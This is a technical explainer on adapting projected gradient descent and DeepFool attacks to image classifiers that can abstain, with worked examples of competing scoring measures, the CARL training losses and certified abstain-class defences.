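# Projected gradient descent and DeepFool against classifiers that can abstain, and how to score the attacks

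## What changes for an attacker when a classifier may abstain

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would notice little or no difference. Resisting such pictures has proved hard, so some researchers have settled for a weaker goal. They let the classifier abstain, meaning that it outputs no label, when an input looks doubtful. Papers also call this rejection or detection, and write it as a or ⊥.

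An attacker who wants a wrong answer from a classifier that can abstain must change the label and also keep the classifier from abstaining. Attacks designed for ordinary classifiers, where any wrong label is enough, often fail to prevent abstention. Two standard attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, therefore need to be redesigned. Researchers also disagree about how to score the redesigned attacks.

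### Logits, budgets and access

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$ of class i. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

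$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explained the effect using a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight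 shifts the model's score by εmn. Even a small picture has thousands of inputs, so changes that are invisible individually can add up to a large shift in the score.

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so every evaluation fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A value of ε means little without its norm. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (about 0.03, a common L∞ budget) gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

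The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise or lower a given score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old principle that a method's security should not depend on keeping the method secret. For a classifier that can abstain, this knowledge includes the rule for abstaining. An attack designed using this knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests against weaker attacks to be of very limited use.

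### Three ways to build in abstention

An input is accepted if the classifier does not abstain on it. An accepted input that the classifier labels wrongly is an accepted misclassification. A perturbation can also cause a forced abstention, in which the classifier abstains on an input it would otherwise have labelled correctly. How an attacker causes either one depends on how the designers built in the option to abstain.

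In one design, from *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), the network has an extra abstain class with its own logit $z_a$, and the classifier abstains whenever that logit is the largest. Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL) trains this class alongside the real ones. On clean (unperturbed) images, the training rewards the correct class as usual. On attacked images, one version of the loss is $-\log(p_y + p_a)$, where $y$ is the correct class, so the network may split its probability between the correct answer and abstention in any way. An attacked image with $p_y = 0.10$ and $p_a = 0.85$ adds almost no loss. Through this training, the network learns where in the space of images to abstain.

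A classifier can abstain without an extra output by rejecting any input for which its highest probability falls below a fixed threshold τ. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set τ so that the classifier abstains on at most 1% of the clean images it labels correctly, which made τ about 0.6 on a dataset of photographed house numbers. The threshold alone offers little protection, because ordinary networks are often confident about adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their attacks drove the error of a normally trained network to 100% among accepted inputs. Stutz and colleagues therefore retrain the network on attacked images, using a target that is the correct label near the clean image and shifts gradually to equal probability for every class as the perturbation grows towards ε.

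Thresholds can also use other measures of doubt. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) set a threshold on the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. They compared many training methods meant to resist attack and found that several made the label harder to change but made the uncertainty score worse at ranking errors as doubtful. A network trained with one of these methods makes fewer mistakes under attack, but a larger share of those can get past the threshold.

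The last design is a consistency check. The classifier abstains if any input within a small radius of the one it received gets a different label, so it abstains near a decision boundary, the surface between regions with different labels. Laidlaw and Feizi use the check as a baseline for CARL, and *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses an idealised form of it in a proof. Searching the whole neighbourhood is infeasible for a deep network, so *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) has the classifier run a short PGD attack on each incoming image and abstain if the attack changes the label. On CIFAR-10 the attack uses ten steps and a radius of 0.0055, chosen so that the classifier abstains on about 5% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. The classifier must therefore run a small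 attack before each answer, and an image passes the check whenever that attack misses a neighbour with a different label.

Randomized smoothing is related to this check. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy, and abstains when no class clearly wins the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that an attacker can make it abstain at a high rate by tuning a perturbation so that two classes nearly tie.

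### How an ordinary attack ends in abstention

Suppose a classifier with an abstain class gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 4 for abstain. An attack that only tries to raise the dog logit above the cat logit might end with 3 for cat, 3.5 for dog and 5 for abstain. The attack has met its goal, but the classifier abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi illustrate the same failure for DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest boundary lies and steps across it. The step crosses the estimated boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, but lands in the region where the classifier abstains.

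When a classifier abstains below a confidence threshold, an attack must raise a wrong class above that threshold, and the usual PGD loss doesn't directly reward this. PGD climbs a chosen loss in small steps while staying within the budget. That loss is normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is highest when the correct class is least probable. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.6, one perturbed image might give the correct class 0.05, one wrong class 0.15 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another might give the correct class 0.30, one wrong class 0.65 and the rest 0.05 between them. The first image has the higher cross-entropy loss (3.0 against 1.2), but the classifier abstains on that image and accepts the second, which it misclassifies. Stutz and colleagues therefore have their attack maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class instead.

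An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label changes, but this leaves the image just past a boundary, where a good consistency check makes the classifier abstain. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to continue until the image is further from any boundary than the check's radius. Suppose the attacker's budget is 8/255 and an ideal check has radius 2/255. A clean image 5/255 from the nearest boundary may still be vulnerable, because the perturbation must exceed 7/255, which is within the budget. If the clean image is 7/255 from the nearest boundary, the attacker would need more than 9/255 to get a wrong label accepted, so the attack can't succeed within the budget, although an ordinary attack could still cross the boundary.

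Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how much an attacker gains by accounting for the abstention rule. They rebuilt a defence that adds an eleventh class, reserved for adversarial examples, to a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first made adversarial examples against the undefended network and passed them to the defended one. The defended network put 98.5% of them in the extra class and classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1 in 100 became accepted misclassifications. They then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the defended network. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The algorithm needed no redesign because it pushes the logit of one chosen digit above all the others, including the eleventh. An attack that only moves away from the correct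 class can end up in the extra class instead.

Newer defences resist attacks better, though far from completely. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the first. The classifier abstains when the second network gives too little probability to the first one's label. Of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had already fooled the first network, the check let through about 57% under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and about 96% under an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0. The success rate over all images could be lower, since these percentages leave out attacks that failed to fool the first network. The gap between the norms is not very surprising, because an L2 budget of 3.0 includes every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows on images of this size, and many more, and the second network was trained only against L∞ attacks.

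### The dispute over scoring

Laidlaw and Feizi do not count an attack as successful if it only makes the classifier abstain. A diagnostic system that abstains can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can stop or hand over to a person, and both outcomes are much better than a wrong answer. Tramèr likewise allows abstention on perturbed images, but his score also penalizes abstention on clean ones. Stutz and colleagues measure errors among the inputs that the classifier accepts. Chen and colleagues object that abstention has drawbacks too, since a person may have to step in if a car's classifier abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign. They therefore penalize abstention, with a penalty that never rises as the perturbation grows. Both sides use the example of self-driving cars, but they disagree about how bad a handover to a person is, which can't be settled without knowing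 the application.

### One classifier, 100 test images

A small invented case makes the scores easier to compare. A classifier that can abstain faces 100 test images and a white-box attacker with budget ε. The images fall into these groups:

| Images | Clean image | Under perturbations within ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | correct | always correct |
| 20 | correct | the attacker can force abstention, but never an accepted misclassification |
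| 15 | correct | the attacker can produce an accepted misclassification |
| 10 | classifier abstains | classifier always abstains |
| 5 | accepted, wrong label | already wrong before any attack |

For the 20 images on which an attacker can force the classifier to abstain, the smallest perturbation that does so has size 0.1ε for 8 images and 0.6ε for the other 12.

One quantity needs no attacker at all. Laidlaw and Feizi define the natural error as the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier either misclassifies or abstains on. Here that is 5 wrong labels and 10 abstentions:

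$$\text{natural error} = \frac{5 + 10}{100} = 15\%$$

Counting abstentions as natural errors prevents a classifier from scoring well by abstaining on everything. Such a classifier would never give a wrong answer, but its natural error would be 100%. However, the combined figure doesn't show how many of the errors are abstentions and how many are wrong labels. One of Laidlaw and Feizi's CARL classifiers for CIFAR-10 has a natural error of about 32%, but it abstains on 30.0% of clean images and mislabels only 1.8%.

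## The view that only an accepted wrong answer is a successful attack

Laidlaw and Feizi hold that an attack has failed if the model abstains. If someone tampers with a scan to hide a tumour, for example, and the diagnostic model abstains, nobody acts on a false result. They add that abstaining is easier than answering, because the model only has to detect that it is uncertain. Similarly, a car can steer around an object, or stop in front of it, without identifying it.

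The argument is strongest where abstention returns a system to what it would have done without a classifier. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer processor, which can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait for the answer. A wrong guess wastes work, but a processor that waits is no slower than one that never guesses, so by that standard an attacker who only makes it wait has done no damage. On ordinary inputs, however, waiting gives up the speed gain that justified guessing, so Blanchard and colleagues count it as a loss there. Chen and colleagues, who oppose counting only accepted wrong answers as successful attacks, list six papers from 2019 to 2022 that accept abstention on any perturbed input as a valid decision.

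### A contest decided by confident mistakes

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) had already written this view into the rules of a contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They noted that a home assistant that is unsure whom to text can ask its owner, while one that is wrongly confident may send a private message to the wrong person. In the contest, defenders would submit a model that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture, with no perturbation budget. An attacker would win with a single picture that the human judges unanimously considered clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle and that the model gave the opposite label. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

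The model could abstain on everything the attackers sent. To keep it from also abstaining on everything else, the rules required it to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly. Abstaining on clean pictures therefore carried no penalty up to a limit of 20% and disqualified the model beyond it, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi penalize each such abstention.

### Adversarial error and the combined objective

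Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output on an image $x$ with correct class $y$, and $a$ for abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi define the adversarial error as

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\neq y \text{ and } f(\tilde{x})\neq a\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 when the classifier accepts the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ and misclassifies it, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one perturbation within the budget achieves this, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the share of all images for which such a perturbation exists.

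In the 100-image example, the attacker can produce an accepted misclassification on 15 images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. The classifier mislabels another 5 before any attack, and these also count because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The adversarial error is therefore 20%. The 20 images on which the attacker can only force abstention and the 10 on which the classifier always abstains do not count as errors.

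A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero, while natural error takes no account of attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore minimise a weighted sum of the two:

$$R(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

The weight λ sets how many clean answers the designer would give up to protect one image. An image that the classifier labels correctly when clean but wrongly under attack adds a penalty of λ. If the classifier abstained on that image and on everything within the budget around it, the penalty would be 1. Abstaining therefore lowers the penalty when λ is 4 and raises it when λ is 1/4.

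The example classifier scores 15% + λ × 20%, which is 35% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 4. A classifier that always abstains scores 100% for every λ, so it beats the example classifier when λ is above 4.25. The penalty for clean abstentions makes always abstaining a bad choice at moderate values of λ, but a designer who sets λ high enough may still prefer it.

Laidlaw and Feizi prove how this exchange works for the consistency check, which abstains near a decision boundary. Let $F(r)$ be the share of clean images that the underlying classifier either mislabels or places within distance $r$ of a boundary. If the check has radius γ, no larger than ε, then

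$$R_{\text{nat}} = F(\gamma), \qquad R_{\text{adv}} \le F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$$

A larger radius lowers the limit on adversarial error, but it also makes the classifier abstain on more clean images, which raises the natural error.

### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr puts both kinds of failure into one measure and uses no adjustable weight. His robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \text{ or } f(\tilde{x})\notin\{y,a\}\}\right]$$

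The first condition depends only on the clean image $x$. An image counts if the classifier mislabels or abstains on $x$, or if it accepts and mislabels some perturbed version of $x$ within the budget. In the example, the 10 images on which the classifier always abstains now count, so the result is 30%.

The two measures disagree only about images of that kind, where the classifier abstains on the clean version and no perturbation within ε gets a wrong label accepted. Adversarial error leaves them out and Tramèr's measure includes them. If a classifier always abstains, every image is of that kind, and the two measures are as far apart as they can be:

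| Classifier | Natural error | Adversarial error | Robust risk with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct on every clean image, abstains on every perturbed one | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under this view, the classifier in the last row scores perfectly on every measure, even though an attacker could make it abstain on any image with the slightest change. Chen and colleagues reject that assessment.

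Tramèr counts each image once. Adding the example's natural and adversarial errors gives 35%, but that total counts the 5 images that are wrong from the start twice. His measure is easy to compare across papers, but it treats abstaining on a clean image as being as bad as accepting a misclassification. A hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis ten times worse than a second test would need a measure that weights the two differently.

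Many papers don't report this number, so Tramèr estimates an upper limit by adding three rates: the share of clean images the classifier mislabels, the share of clean images on which it abstains, and the share of adversarial examples it accepts. The sum can be too high because one image may count more than once. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second-network check on CIFAR-10, the rates under an L∞ attack are about 7.0%, 5.6% and 57.2%, for a sum of roughly 70%. However, the 57.2% may be too low, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed each attack at one assigned wrong class, while the definition allows the attacker to try all nine.

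### Free abstention on a stream of inputs

Learning theorists have applied the same accounting to a classifier that learns as it works. In the model of Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, inputs arrive one at a time for $T$ rounds, and each belongs to one of two classes. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may insert any number of others, of any kind. The learner predicts a class or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Its error is

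$$\text{Error} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong label in round } t\} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\text{round } t \text{ is clean and the learner abstains}\}$$

Wrong labels count in every round, while abstentions count only on clean inputs.

If a learner can't abstain without penalty, an adversary can defeat it even on a simple problem. Suppose the correct rule labels every number above some unknown cut-off as positive. The adversary can keep submitting numbers between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, and whatever the learner answers, some cut-off makes every answer wrong. A learner that can abstain without penalty can decline to answer in that gap. Goel and colleagues found a method whose total error grows at most in proportion to $d^2\log T$, however many inputs the adversary inserts, if the learner knows the clean distribution. Here $d$ is the VC dimension,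 the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-off rules. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the number of mistakes to the order of $d\log T$, with at most two abstentions on clean inputs on average.

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that some problems with $d=1$ then force an error of order $\sqrt{T}$. Blanchard and colleagues worked out the full tradeoff between mistakes and clean abstentions for an adversary who chooses the insertions in advance. For any $0 \le \alpha < 1$, a learner can keep its mistakes to order $T^{\alpha}$ and its clean abstentions to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$, and on the hardest problems no learner can improve on both. With a million rounds and $d=1$, ignoring constant factors, that allows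 about 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 clean abstentions.

The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted, so it can't tell which of its abstentions will count against it. An image classifier has the same difficulty, because whether an abstention counts against it depends on whether someone has altered the image. These theorems don't predict error rates for image networks, which face small perturbations rather than unlimited insertions. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) comes closer to that setting. It studies two-class problems in which an adversary perturbs the observations, and it also finds a trade-off between performance on clean inputs and robustness.

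### How CARL trains a network for this criterion

Laidlaw and Feizi designed CARL, their method for training an abstain class, to minimise the combined objective. That objective counts errors, and a tiny change to the network's parameters usually leaves every count the same, so the network can't learn from it directly. CARL replaces each count with a surrogate, a smooth loss that is low when the network behaves as desired.

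For clean images the surrogate is the usual cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which gives no credit for abstaining. For attacked images, Laidlaw and Feizi wanted a loss that approaches zero when either the correct class or the abstain class approaches probability 1, and that grows without limit when the two probabilities together approach 0. They tried two:

$$\ell^{(1)} = -\log(p_y+p_a), \qquad \ell^{(2)} = (-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$$

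The first depends only on the total of the two probabilities. The second multiplies two penalties, one for doubting the correct class and one for not abstaining. If either penalty is close to zero, the product is usually small. Four possible outputs on an attacked image show how the losses behave:

| Output on the attacked image | $p_y$ | $p_a$ | $-\log p_y$ | $\ell^{(1)}$ | $\ell^{(2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
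| Correct | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Abstains | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Split between the two | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| One wrong class has 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 8.97 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is as high for abstaining as for the wrong answer, so training a network with it on attacked images would not favor abstaining over answering wrongly. Both of CARL's losses clearly distinguish the two.

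A sum loss $\ell^{(1)}$ below about 0.41 rules out an accepted misclassification. Below that value, $p_y+p_a$ is above 2/3, so at least one of the two exceeds 1/3 and every wrong class is below 1/3. The output is then either correct or an abstention. The product loss, by contrast, can penalize a confident correct answer. With $p_y=0.99$ it should be almost zero, but it comes to about 1.2 if $p_a$ is as small as $10^{-50}$. In practice, Laidlaw and Feizi found no significant difference between the error rates that the two losses produced.

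The full training loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\ell(\tilde{x}) + \eta\,\|G(x)\|_1$$

where ℓ is either of the two surrogates and $\tilde{x}$ is an attacked version of the image, which CARL finds with a form of PGD adapted to the abstain class. $G$ is the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit. Keeping it small stops the gap from changing abruptly between neighbouring images, and Laidlaw and Feizi found that this helped on images outside the training set. They set its weight η to 0.02.

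The first two terms can conflict. The abstaining output in the table would have a loss of 3.00 on a clean image but has a loss of only 0.05 under $\ell^{(1)}$ on an attacked one, and the two images may look identical. The weight λ determines which term prevails when the network can't satisfy both. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell^{(1)}$, raising λ from 1/2 to 4 increased abstentions on clean images from 3.7% to 45.3%. In training, however, λ multiplies a surrogate rather than a share of errors, so its values aren't quite equivalent to those in the combined objective. The scale also depends on which surrogate is used. In the table, the same wrong answer has a loss of 2.30 under one and 8.97 under the other.

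### An abstain class with a guarantee

Laidlaw and Feizi measured CARL's adversarial error by attacking it, so a stronger attack could raise the figure. In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, trained a network with an abstain class in such a way that a calculation can prove that no attack within the budget will succeed. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write the condition for each wrong class $k$ as

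$$\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon}\max\left(z_y-z_k,\; z_a-z_k\right) \ge 0$$

For every allowed perturbation, either the correct logit or the abstain logit must be at least as high as the logit of class $k$. If this holds for all wrong classes, the attacker can't get any of them accepted.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large networks. Sheikholeslami and colleagues adapt interval bound propagation instead. This method starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every possible result. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, and it gives an upper limit on the error.

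Their training also needs a loss that accepts either outcome, so they use the smaller of $-\log p_y$ and $-\log p_a$. When both probabilities are 0.475, this loss is 0.74, while CARL's sum loss is 0.05, so the network can reach a low loss only by giving one of the two outcomes a high probability. They add a loss for clean images and another for attacked images that gives no credit for abstaining.

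The guarantee comes with a high error rate on unattacked images. For an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved a robust error below 63.63%, but the network failed on 55.6% of the images even without an attack. Baharlouei and colleagues later gave the network several abstain classes, reasoning that one might not capture every kind of attacked image. At first the network sent all the attacked images to a few of these classes. After the researchers changed the training to spread the images out, the share of images with a proof rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 compared with a single abstain class.

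## Projected gradient descent against a classifier with an abstain class

Baharlouei and colleagues compute proofs that give an upper bound on a classifier's adversarial error. An attack gives a lower bound, which gets closer to the true error as the attack gets better at finding adversarial examples.

Most researchers search for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a first-order attack, which means it uses the network's gradients but no higher derivatives. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used first-order attack. Its standard form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The attacker picks a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, and PGD uses the gradients to increase it. Laidlaw and Feizi used the same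 search with a different loss to attack classifiers with an abstain class.

### How PGD searches

PGD starts from the clean image or from a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Under an L∞ budget, PGD moves every value by the same small amount α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The budget limits each value separately, so moving some values less than others would save nothing. Finally, a projection returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest point inside it. With Π for the projection and ℓ for the loss, one step is

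$$\tilde{x}^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x}^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\,\ell(\tilde{x}^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

Suppose a pixel value is 0.500 in the clean image and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The value may range from 0.469 to 0.531. If it has reached 0.526 and a step of 2/255 takes it to 0.534, the projection sets it back to 0.531. PGD also keeps every value between 0 and 1 so the result is a valid image. Under an L2 budget, PGD moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and if the total change from the clean image is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

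The attack takes many small steps because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network without attacked images, and it classified 95.2% of images correctly before any attack, 32.7% after a single step of the full size ε, and 3.5% after PGD. The steps must also be long enough in total to cross the allowed region, which is 2ε wide in each pixel value. Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 in some of their tests, and Laidlaw and Feizi test their networks with 100 steps of 2ε/100.

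PGD can end at a local maximum, an image with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest within the budget. Attackers therefore often repeat the search from several random starts. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist PGD. It classified 91.8% of the images correctly after one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% when the attacker used the best of 20 runs.

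The attacker also needs a stopping rule. Success is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so PGD maximizes a smooth substitute. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that checks every intermediate image for actual success and can stop at the first one that passes. Against a classifier that can abstain, the attack must check that the output is neither the correct class nor an abstention. The check used for classifiers that can't abstain, that the output is no longer correct, would stop the attack as soon as the classifier abstained.

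### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Laidlaw and Feizi adapted the substitute from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Carlini and Wagner wanted a function whose sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, and they compared seven candidates. On MNIST, with target digits chosen at random, their attacks succeeded every time with both a function of the logits and cross-entropy, but the average L2 change was 3.47 with the former and 4.35 with the latter.

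Carlini and Wagner's function is for attacks that aim at one chosen class, and their attack minimises it. Laidlaw and Feizi use a version for attacks that accept any wrong class, and PGD maximises it:

$$\ell_{\text{cw}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is the Carlini-Wagner loss, or margin loss. It is positive exactly when some other logit is above the correct one.

Another advantage of the margin loss is that its gradient doesn't fade when the network is confident. It is the gradient of one logit minus the gradient of another, whatever the probabilities are. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the gradient of cross-entropy does fade, because every term in it carries a factor of either $1-p_y$ or the probability of a wrong class, and all of these approach zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. They attacked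 a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had little success. The same attack worked much better when they divided all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's predicted classes.

Still, no loss is best against every network. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) ran PGD with three losses on 25 networks and found the margin loss the most reliable on average. One CIFAR-10 network had 56.0% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 51.9% under the margin-loss attack, but cross-entropy was slightly stronger on a few other networks.

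### Four losses for a network that can abstain

The margin loss treats abstain like any other incorrect class. Suppose the logits for an attacked image are 2 for the correct class, 5 for abstain, 4 for dog and 1 for ship. The margin loss is 5 − 2 = +3. A positive value normally means that the attack succeeded, but here the classifier abstains. The gradient is also misleading, because PGD would follow it and raise the abstain logit further.

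Laidlaw and Feizi tried four replacements. The abstain loss compares the best wrong class with whichever is higher of the correct class and the abstain class:

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{i\notin\{y,a\}} z_i - \max(z_y, z_a)$$

The sum loss subtracts both logits instead of the higher one:

$$\ell_{\text{sum}} = \max_{i\notin\{y,a\}} z_i - (z_y + z_a)$$

The other two change during the run. If the attack is at step $t$ out of $T$, the interp loss moves gradually from the margin loss to the abstain loss, and the switch loss changes from one to the other halfway:

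$$\ell_{\text{interp}} = \left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)\ell_{\text{cw}} + \tfrac{t}{T}\,\ell_{\text{abstain}}$$

$$\ell_{\text{switch}} = \begin{cases}\ell_{\text{cw}} & t < T/2\\ \ell_{\text{abstain}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the logits above, the losses are:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 − 2 | +3 |
| Abstain | 4 − 5 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 − (2 + 5) | −3 |
| Interp, halfway through the run | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) | +1 |
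| Switch, first half | 5 − 2 | +3 |
| Switch, second half | 4 − 5 | −1 |

Only the abstain loss is positive exactly when the classifier accepts an input and misclassifies it, which happens when a wrong class scores higher than both the correct class and the abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues' condition for a proof holds for every wrong class if no perturbation within the budget can make this loss positive.

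The sum loss is also negative in the example, but its sign doesn't reliably show whether an attack has succeeded. Subtracting 4 from all the logits gives −2, 1, 0 and −3. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the classifier still abstains, but the sum loss becomes 0 − (−2 + 1) = +1. It can also be negative when the attack has succeeded. With logits of 3 for the correct class, 3 for abstain and 4 for dog, the classifier accepts the image as a dog, and the sum loss is −2.

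The sum loss adds one logit and subtracts two, so adding a constant to all of them changes its value. Croce and Hein favour a loss that stays the same when every logit is increased by a constant or multiplied by a positive number, since neither changes the classifier's decision. The margin and abstain losses stay the same when a constant is added but not when the logits are multiplied, while the sum loss can change in both cases. A fixed constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it wouldn't change PGD's path. But if a perturbation lowers all the logits by 1, the sum loss rises by 1 although the attack is no closer to success, and PGD may use part of its budget on such changes.

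The sum loss may still be useful because it pushes down both the correct logit and the abstain logit at every step. The abstain loss pushes down only the higher of the two, and the other may rise.

The sign of the interp loss is no guide to success until near the end. If the logits in the example stayed as they are, it would fall steadily from +3 to −1 and pass zero three quarters of the way through. Its gradient shows what it does instead. Write $s$ for $t/T$. While abstain has the highest logit and dog is the best wrong class,

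$$\nabla\ell_{\text{interp}} = s\,\nabla z_{\text{dog}} + (1-2s)\,\nabla z_a - (1-s)\,\nabla z_y$$

The attack raises the abstain logit in the first half of the run, ignores it at the halfway point, and lowers it afterwards. It therefore moves away from the correct answer first, even if that leads to abstention, and then moves away from abstention.

### Masked gradients

CARL trains the network on perturbed images, so it needs an attack at every training step. Laidlaw and Feizi tried having PGD maximise the same loss that training minimises, which is $-\log(p_y+p_a)$ or the product $(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$. This led to gradient masking, in which the network looks robust only because its gradient points the attack in unhelpful directions. Training also often failed to converge.

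The formula for the first loss suggests one reason. With $q = p_y+p_a$, its gradient is

$$\sum_{i\notin\{y,a\}} p_i\nabla z_i \;-\; (1-q)\,\frac{p_y\nabla z_y+p_a\nabla z_a}{q}$$

The probabilities $p_i$ in the first part add up to $1-q$, so both parts vanish as $q$ approaches 1. If the correct logit is 20 above every wrong one, each $p_i$ is about two billionths. Computer arithmetic can round an entry of such a small gradient to zero, which gives PGD no direction for that entry. Small nonzero entries do no harm, since PGD uses only their signs. Another problem with the product loss is that it can be high for a confident correct answer, so PGD may increase it without getting any closer to a wrong answer.

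If PGD barely moves the images during training, training on them does little to make the network robust, even though the loss is low. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore use separate losses for the attack and for training. PGD finds a perturbed image by gradient ascent on the abstain or interp loss, and the network is then trained on that image by minimising one of CARL's own losses. In the example with a lead of 20, the abstain loss still has a full-size gradient, $\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y$, where $i$ is the highest-scoring wrong class.

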